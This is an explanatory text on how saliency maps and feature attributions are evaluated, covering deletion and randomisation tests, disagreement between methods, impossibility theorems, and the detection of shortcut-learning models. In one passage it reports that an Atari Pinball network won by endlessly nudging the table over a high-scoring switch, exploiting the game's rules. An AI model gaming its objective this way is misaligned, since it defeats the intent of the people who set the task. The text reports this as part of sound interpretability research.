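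They first checked the test on invented data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They ranked the features in the worst order, with the useless ones at the top. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong explanation would have passed the deletion test. When they retrained it, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the useful ones.

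The main experiment covered photographs of everyday objects, food and birds, with five training runs for each condition. Maps from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random rankings at every level of removal. SmoothGrad did no better, and with two of the three underlying methods it did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy slope before averaging, and VarGrad uses the variance of the slopes across the noisy copies. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why these variants worked, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

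That difference suggests a problem with the test. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so a new network can recover much of the information lost when scattered pixels are removed. A map of scattered dots could therefore describe the original network accurately and still get a bad score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar split on small images. When Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation chose the pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth blobs, did much better.

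Retraining also replaces the network that the map was meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that if accuracy falls, the original network very probably used the removed pixels. But if accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may still have used them. Suppose the first hospital crops the marker out of every film and trains a new classifier, which learns to use the lungs instead and also gets 90% right. The test would rate the marker as unimportant, even though the old classifier used almost nothing else.

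The missing pixels can also give away the answer, because a retrained network can use their positions as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right of each picture. A perfect map marks the object, so the software greys it out. The retrained network can then get every picture right by noticing which side is grey, and the perfect map receives the worst possible score.

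Rong and colleagues express the leak in terms of information, measured in bits:

information in the damaged image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the hole − correction

The correction is the information about the class that the shape of the hole would add for someone who already had the damaged image. In the left-or-right task, the answer is worth one bit. The remaining pixels contain none of it, and the shape of the hole contains all of it. The grey hole is easy to see, so knowing its shape adds nothing and the correction is 0. The damaged image therefore still contains 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If software could fill the hole so well that nobody could find it, the correction would be 1 and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is the right result for a perfect map.

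Their method, ROAD, comes close to this by estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours and adding a little noise. Rong and colleagues found that, because the filled-in images look more natural, they could skip the retraining and reduce computation by up to 99%. Researchers can remove either the most or the least important pixels first, and these two orders had often ranked the same methods differently. ROAD made the rankings more consistent. Researchers still use it, for example to compare a new method with others in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

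### Replacing the network with a random one

Another test changes the network and keeps the image the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a method's map nearly unchanged, the map can't show what the network learned or help anyone find faults in the network.

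They ran the test in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the top layer's weights with random values, then did the same to each layer below in turn without restoring the layers above, making a new map after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others unchanged. The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and two smaller ones, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. The cascade had 17 steps for Inception.

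Adebayo and colleagues compared the old and new maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used a standard index of structural similarity between images and compared the directions of the edges.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when no trained weights were left.

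For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new maps dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, if the signs of the pixel scores were kept. Pixels that had counted for the class were now as likely to count against it. When the signs were ignored, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomized, so a person judging by eye would have missed the change.

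This happens because both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the black background of an MNIST picture stays at 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit survives. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying a picture by random numbers instead of gradients and finding that the picture's structure dominated the result.

For their other test, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. Their network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. An explanation of what this network has learned about digits should therefore look quite different from one for a network trained on the true labels. Maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The digit also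 remained visible with Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, though many pixels switched between positive and negative evidence.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The output looked strikingly like the guided backpropagation maps, and it also seemed to highlight the parts of the picture that mattered. They traced the similarity to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. In an area of even colour, those units all do the same thing, so the gradient is uniform. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the weights are random.

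The test can rule out a method but cannot show that it is faithful. The plain gradient passed, but Hooker and colleagues found its rankings worse than random, and it also fails when a score has saturated.

### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the randomization test may also reject methods unfairly. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a network with random weights may still respond to the digit. The digit is also the right thing to highlight for a trained network, so the two maps can be similar and both correct. The same could happen with ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the centre.

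Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network needs image features that an untrained one has no reason to pick out. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits, and the network had to say whether a picture was complete. A second network looked for an added shape, a rectangle or an empty circle, while a third identified the digit in the same pictures. The second and third networks were each right 99% of the time. Another task placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

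Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. It highlighted the added shape for the network that classified shapes and the digit for the network that classified digits, and both maps differed from the random network's. On the photograph pairs, it highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test was no longer a reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

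This is a good objection to the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. But Yona and Greenfeld compared only two methods, mostly by showing example maps, and they chose tasks where a difference was likely. Someone who uses guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs still can't tell whether a convincing map comes from what the network learned or from the outlines in the picture. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) separately criticizes the cascading version of the test.

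### Tasks with a known answer

The tasks that Yona and Greenfeld built also get round the lack of a correct explanation to compare against. A network can't name the added shape 99% of the time without using it, so anyone can check whether a map highlights the right object. The invented data from Hooker and colleagues allow the same kind of check, because only four features carried any information. So does the formula for the pneumonia classifier, which showed that the map with the white baseline was misleading.

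The design of the task limits how precise the known answer is. The network for the photograph pairs was right about 77% of the time, so it may sometimes have used the wrong picture. In those cases, a map that highlighted the wrong picture would have been faithful. A designer may also know that the network used the espresso without knowing whether it used the cup, the foam or the colour. A method that works on a shape pasted next to a digit may not work on a scan where the evidence is faint and spread out. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in real images to see whether an explanation exposes it.

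### Seven saliency methods on breast scans

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the details of a deletion test matter for a medical model. Their vision transformer sorted single-breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They kept 116 of their 1,022 scans for testing. They tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and several that use the transformer's attention weights, and removed 5% of the image patches at a time.

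They replaced the patches in four ways. Black and white patches had extreme values, outside the range of anything in the test scans. Minimum-intensity patches took the darkest value in the scan itself. Attention masking left the image alone and blocked the chosen patches from the transformer's calculation, so that they had no influence on the output. These are the deletion areas for two of the best methods, the weakest one, and a random order (lower is better):

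| Order of removal | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The top two did change places, but they differed by at most 0.010, well within the measurement uncertainty, so these figures can't show which is better. The replacement had a larger effect on how the methods compared with a random order of removal. With black patches, every method was within 0.01 of random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.176. A hospital that had tested only with black patches might have concluded that all the maps were worthless,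 when the damage had probably confused the model so badly that the order of removal hardly mattered.

The choice of patch may matter less for photographs. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on photographs using black pixels, and reports that the trends stayed the same with blurring, random noise and other replacements. One possible reason for the difference is that photographs contain black pixels, while the black patches in the MRI study had values that never occurred in the scans.

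The breast study also shows that some methods have an advantage that has little to do with how they find evidence. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class, while a map made from attention weights alone is the same for every class. A deletion test follows one class, so it favours maps made for that class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 and 0.413 of the two pure attention methods. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking might differ for a better one.

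When a network labels a dog a husky, a person may want to know why it chose "husky" at all, or why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". Suppose removing some fur lowers the probabilities of both breeds equally. The deletion test counts this fur as important because the probability of "husky" falls, but the fur doesn't help the network distinguish the two breeds. For the second question, Elisha and colleagues measure how the gap between the two probabilities changes as pixels are removed. A map can do well on one question and badly on the other, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which question was tested.

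### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for their number, found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to match the emotions in the pictures. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 independent tests on pure noise produce about 50 false alarms.

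*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanation methods have the same weakness, because many of them return convincing results for networks that have learned nothing. Its experiments use probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the numbers inside a network. Probes on a trained copy of BERT, an older language model, did better than guessing at every layer. They also did better than guessing on 100 copies with random weights, and the trained network's advantage over these copies was not statistically significant at any layer. The words in a review already reveal much of its sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

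A similar experiment tested whether a small language model's representations of place names contain the places' latitude and longitude. Before the first layer, a probe already explained about 45% of the variation in these coordinates. The trained layers improved this slightly, while random layers in copies of the model reduced it to about 38%, and the difference was clear by the last layers. The comparison confirmed that training had added something, but less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

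The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would apply the same method to many random versions of the network, score each explanation, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. For a saliency map, the score could be the correlation between the attributions and the actual effects of changing the pixels. If 3 of 20 random networks match the real one, p is 4/21, or 0.19, and the result could easily be chance. If none do, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This takes no retraining. The paper also wants researchers to report how much an explanation varies with the data and settings.

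Several explanations can fit a model equally well. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and a comparison with random networks does not solve it. Its example is a network with two internal units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test the explanation "the output depends only on A", a researcher switches B off, and the output doesn't change. But "the output depends only on B" passes the matching test, in which A is switched off, and "the output depends on both" fits both results. To separate these explanations, the researcher can force A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which rules out "only B". Forcing B to 1 rules out "only A" in the same way. When researchers have no experiment that separates the candidates, the paper says they should report all of them.

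For saliency maps, the paper relies on the results of Adebayo and colleagues, so the objection from Yona and Greenfeld applies here too. A random network may highlight the digit for a good reason, but if trained and untrained networks give the same map, the map is no evidence that training taught the network to use the digit. A developer who wants to know what training changed should compare with random weights. Changing pixels and measuring the effect is enough to find which ones affect a particular output. The paper also suggests other comparisons, such as randomising a single block or using a partly trained copy, and says its approach isn't meant for exploratory work or for studies of what people understand from an explanation.

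## What can feature attributions not tell anyone?

Different attribution methods often give different explanations for the same decision, such as a model's refusal of a loan. Faithfulness tests often conflict too, so they do not settle which explanation to believe. Researchers have also proved that some popular methods cannot reliably answer questions that people routinely use them for.

### Different methods on the same model

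Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The interviewees worked at American technology and finance companies and used LIME, SHAP and gradient methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 said the results often disagreed. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

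All but one thought that the sizes of the attributions were not comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a fitted formula while SHAP gives shares of a total. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into scores, such as:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement is stricter than feature agreement because it counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both lists. Suppose one method ranks income first, debt second and age third, and another ranks debt first, income second and job third. The lists share two of three features, so feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement on every kind of model and data they tried.

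Researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The sample was small, but the participants used these tools regularly, so less experienced users are unlikely to do better.

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct, because a gradient and a SHAP value measure different things. A person who picks a favourite method is also choosing what to measure, perhaps without knowing it.

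*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much disagreement remains. Users would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can share the same fault. Taimeskhanov and Garreau warn that methods with the same axioms may all tend to act as edge detectors, as gradient times input does. Research has also shown that people can manipulate LIME and SHAP explanations.

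### Different models with the same prediction

Two people who both use SHAP can get different explanations for the same prediction if they trained different models. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, with average accuracies from 79% to 83%. Thackshanaramana then took only the test cases on which all five models gave the same answer, about 68% of the total, and compared how each pair of models ranked the features by SHAP value. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

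The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. One reason for the difference is that logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, while in a tree-based model a feature's share of the score can depend on the other features, as in the risk score where a fever added 10 points without a cough and 40 with one.

Among defendants in the COMPAS data whom both models rated high-risk, XGBoost relied most on prior convictions and logistic regression on age. On census data, sex was often among the top three features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model a company had trained. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a defendant who asks for the reason learns only how that model works, and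 another model could have produced the same rating for a different reason.

The size of this effect is uncertain. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five of the datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, which may account for some of the difference.

Thackshanaramana's main evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement is an experiment that trained all models on the same data. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.37. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report in *The Attribution Impossibility* that XGBoost produces identical models whatever the seed, unless it trains on random samples of the rows or columns, which it does not do by default. If Thackshanaramana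 kept the default settings, as in the main study, the two XGBoost models were identical. Neural networks also disagreed with one another in 34.4% of comparisons, so the type of model cannot be the only cause.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each explanation, which is the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models that agree on the prediction:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(i, j)

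Here ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the rankings from models i and j, and the sum covers every pair. One high-risk defendant had a score of 0.38. Thackshanaramana suggests reporting an explanation if the score is above 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if it is below 0.5. Thackshanaramana tested this by calculating the score from four models and checking whether a fifth agreed. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when the score was high and 34.1% when it was low.

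The study derived these thresholds from the same datasets it tested them on. Calculating the score also requires several trained models, and a high score does not rule out a mistake that all of them share. If the hospital trained five classifiers on its own films, all five would probably rely on the metal marker, and the score would be close to 1.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

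A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a classifier reacts to a marker. Both are asking how the model's output would change if one feature changed a little, and people often infer the answer from an attribution's sign or size.

Consider three invented models with a single feature x, each explained at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. Model A is f(x) = x. Model B climbs in a straight line from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls with a slope of −2, passing through 1 at x = 1. Model C starts at 1, falls to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and then rises with a slope of 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), so Integrated Gradients and SHAP have to agree:

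| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution at x = 1 | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

x has the same attribution in A and B, but raising x increases A's output and lowers B's. In C, x has an attribution of 0, yet a small change in x has exactly the same effect as in A. A positive attribution does not mean that raising a feature raises the output, and an attribution of 0 does not mean that the feature has no effect on it.

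In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Someone has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with it", and sees only the attributions. Their decision rule can be anything that turns attributions into a probability of answering "falls". It has two measures of quality:

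specificity = the lowest probability of answering "rises", over all the models that rise

sensitivity = the lowest probability of answering "falls", over all the models that fall

Both use the lowest probability because the person does not know which model they have and wants a rule that works for all of them.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, which includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The proof needs two assumptions:

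- The feature can vary around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. A black image or a set of training examples normally does.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either of the two ways near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such functions.

Under these assumptions, every decision rule satisfies

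specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "falls" gives 0 + 1 = 1. No rule that uses only the attributions can guarantee a higher sum than guessing. Completeness and linearity are compatible, since SHAP has both, although Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that they contradict each other.

The proof works by changing the model far from the input. Suppose one model equals x everywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and another equals 2 − x there. Both output 1 at x = 1, but the first rises and the second falls. For any number φ, let both models output 1 − φ at the baseline of 0, with a straight line joining that point to the rest. Both attributions are then 1 − (1 − φ) = φ. The decision rule receives the same number for both models, so it answers "falls" with the same probability h. It is right with probability 1 − h about the rising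 model and h about the falling one, which add up to 1. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

The theorem is about guarantees over all possible models, so a rule could still work well on the models that people actually train, which may not resemble these awkward constructions. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed that even for very simple models such as ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the sign of the attribution can disagree with the slope more than a quarter of the time. For example, suppose a = 1, and x averages 0 and x² averages 0.6 over the baseline data. At x = 1 the slope is 1, so the score is rising, but the attribution is the score there (0) minus the baseline average (0.6), which is −0.6.

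They also ran experiments on five tables of data and three collections of small images, with ten trained networks for each. For 20 test inputs, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They then checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the network was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method beat guessing on the images. But the image tests used single pixels, so they provide little evidence about whether a large bright region on a saliency map matters.

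Users do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and others, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The rules may have had no effect, but the values could not establish that. For example, a risk score might be 30ab − 15a, where a is 1 if the patient has a fever, b is 1 if the patient has a cough, and each is 0 otherwise. A patient with both symptoms scores 15. The fever subtracts 15 if it is counted before the cough and adds 15 if it is counted after, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Yet without the fever, the patient would score 0 instead of 15.

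Attributions are reliable in some settings. If the model is a weighted sum, all the common methods give the right answer. If the model has a gradient at the input, the gradient is also correct for small enough changes. At x = 1, it is 1 for A and C and −2 for B. For larger changes, anyone who can run the model can change the feature and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough such queries give the right answer if there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

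### Advice on how to change a decision

A refused applicant who wants a different decision needs recourse, meaning a change within their reach that would reverse the refusal. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point to such a change whenever one exists. People also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical applicants get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema and colleagues proved that no attribution method can always be both recourse sensitive and stable.

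Suppose a lender approves loans of up to $5,000 and secured loans of $15,000 or more, and refuses everything in between. Applicants can change the amount they ask for by at most $5,000. Someone who asked for $9,000 can succeed only by asking for less, so the attribution for "amount" should be negative. Someone who asked for $11,000 can succeed only by asking for more, so it should be positive. If the attribution changes smoothly with the amount, it must be zero somewhere between them. An applicant who asked for that amount gets no advice on whether to ask for more or less, even though every applicant in this range has a change that would work.

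The alternative is an attribution that jumps from negative to positive at $10,000. Everyone gets useful advice from it, but applicants who asked for $9,999 and $10,001 get opposite advice. The jump is correct because the lender's rule treats those two applicants differently. A user who rejects every unstable explanation as faulty would therefore reject some correct ones.

Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and their result also covers counterfactual explanations. One way to avoid the conflict is to allow several answers, so that the applicant who asked for exactly $10,000 learns that either direction would work. In the example, the conflict arises only where the best direction switches, so many applicants could still get advice that is both useful and stable. The theorem from Bilodeau and colleagues is broader in that it applies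 at any input, but it covers only complete and linear methods.

### Correlated features and retraining

Organisations often retrain their models, which can change the ranking of correlated features. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset in which the largest perimeter and largest area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. One measurement had the higher average SHAP value in 52% of the models, and the other did in the remaining 48%. If a researcher had trained only one model, the random seed would have determined which measurement they reported as more important.

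Caraker and colleagues prove that such a ranking cannot have three properties at once. It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives that feature a larger attribution. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained model. It is complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up to a total. The proof assumes that retraining can produce two models that rank a pair of correlated features, such as income and debt, in opposite orders:

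1. One model gives income the larger attribution, and the other gives it to debt.
2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Suppose it is income.
3. A stable ranking must then put income first for both models.
4. A faithful ranking must put debt first for the second model, which is a contradiction.

The same argument works if the ranking puts debt first. The proof is also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that the models disagree, so the practical question is how often they do. A high correlation between two features does not always make their order unstable. In data on loans from the company Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

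Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 XGBoost models on each and looked at every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if at least 3 of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets (68%). The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

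With only 20 models, the survey could miss unstable pairs. Its power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was 32% for a pair that reverses in 10% of models. Caraker and colleagues also give the power as about 60% in places, but by their own calculations this applies to a pair that reverses in 15% of models. They conclude that 68% is a lower bound and that the true figure is probably between 75% and 85%.

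That conclusion does not account for false alarms. A pair that really reverses in only 5% of models still has a 7.5% chance of reversing in at least 3 of 20. A dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent. This may partly explain why datasets with many features had such a high rate. The survey also counted a dataset as unstable even if the only unstable pair was at the bottom of the ranking, so it does not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets.

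The consequences can still be serious for individuals. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

Their remedy, called DASH, is to train several models with different seeds and average each feature's SHAP values over all of them. If the average gap between two features is small compared with how much it varies, the method reports a tie. The number of models needed to keep the order of two features wrong no more than 5% of the time is about

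M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap in importance between them and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gap is half its standard deviation, 11 models are enough. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the ratio is about 0.15, so it takes about 120.

On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the share of reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%. According to the paper's summary, averaging 25 models brings the share below 1%, but the order of perimeter and area still reversed 29.8% of the time. Those two features may be so close in importance that a tie is the only sensible answer. A company could also remove one of them, but the new model might make different predictions.

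Averaging better shows which features tend to matter for this kind of model and data, but it can misdescribe the model in use. Suppose the hospital retrains its X-ray classifier 25 times, and five versions rely on the marker while the other 20 rely on the lungs. The average would give the marker a fifth of the importance it has in those five, even if the hospital had installed one of them. Caraker and colleagues recommend that people debugging a particular model look at its own SHAP values, with a warning that the ranking may change after retraining.

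## How are models that are right for the wrong reasons found out?

Attributions carry few guarantees, but researchers have used them to catch models that relied on shortcuts. In the clearest cases, a heatmap only led them to suspect a shortcut, and they confirmed it by changing the images and running the model again.

### A tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns across a picture and takes a weighted sum of the summary. The network had the better average score on the test pictures, about 72% against 60%, but both recognised horses very well.

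Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the two classifiers recognized horses in different ways. The network's maps were brightest on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was typical of horse pictures in particular. Nobody had noticed, because hardly anyone looks through thousands of training pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag didn't hurt the classifier's score.

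Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" became much weaker, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they don't depend on any rule for dividing up a score.

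They also studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network was moving the ball next to a high-scoring switch and nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it endlessly. That wins the game as Atari programmed it, but a real pinball table would register a tilt and end the ball after a few hard nudges.

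The choice of explanation method mattered in another game, Breakout, where networks learn to dig a tunnel through the side of a brick wall. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed the tunnel becoming more important as training went on. Plain gradient maps gave the tunnel no importance, so anyone using only those maps would have missed the change of strategy.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow and can miss a rare shortcut. If 1% of the images contain the shortcut, a person who looks at 50 random heatmaps has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each.

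SpRAy makes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and measures how similar they are. To see how it finds the number of groups, take a simplified case with four maps, two of them bright in one corner and two bright in the middle. Let the similarity be 1 for two maps of the same kind and 0.1 for two of different kinds. The software builds a table with a row and a column for each map. The diagonal holds each map's total similarity to the others, which is 1.2, and the other cells hold the similarities with a minus sign:

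| | Corner A | Corner B | Middle A | Middle B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner A | 1.2 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Corner B | −1 | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle A | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −1 |
| Middle B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | 1.2 |

It then calculates the table's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise its structure. Here they are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Two small eigenvalues followed by a jump mean that the maps fall into two groups.

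The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for the horse pictures fell into four groups. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other things that appear at riding events. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy groups heatmaps by how they look, so a person still has to recognise that two of the groups show the same tag.

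SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder model. The network accepts only square images, so the developers had padded oblong photographs by repeating their border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this earlier when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

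### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

During the pandemic, researchers reported many AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems with explanation methods in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, they also used generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic artificial images. They found that the systems relied on features unrelated to the disease, and that systems that had seemed accurate failed on X-rays from new hospitals.

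DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers collected the training data, which they call a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. If all the X-rays of infected patients come from one collection and all those of healthy people from another, any consistent difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the X-rays or the machine settings, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Models often learn such differences more easily than faint changes in the lungs.

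Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers, called "detectives", that each test for one suspected feature, such as image sharpness, so they can miss shortcuts that nobody thought to test for. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 films from the others better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The tests revealed both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled early on, but neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals put together.

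### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Anyone who saw the horse heatmaps could tell that a tag has nothing to do with horses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022) studied what happens when an engineer receives a faulty model and does not know what to look for. They mention a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, and a scanner type is much harder to see in a heatmap than a tag.

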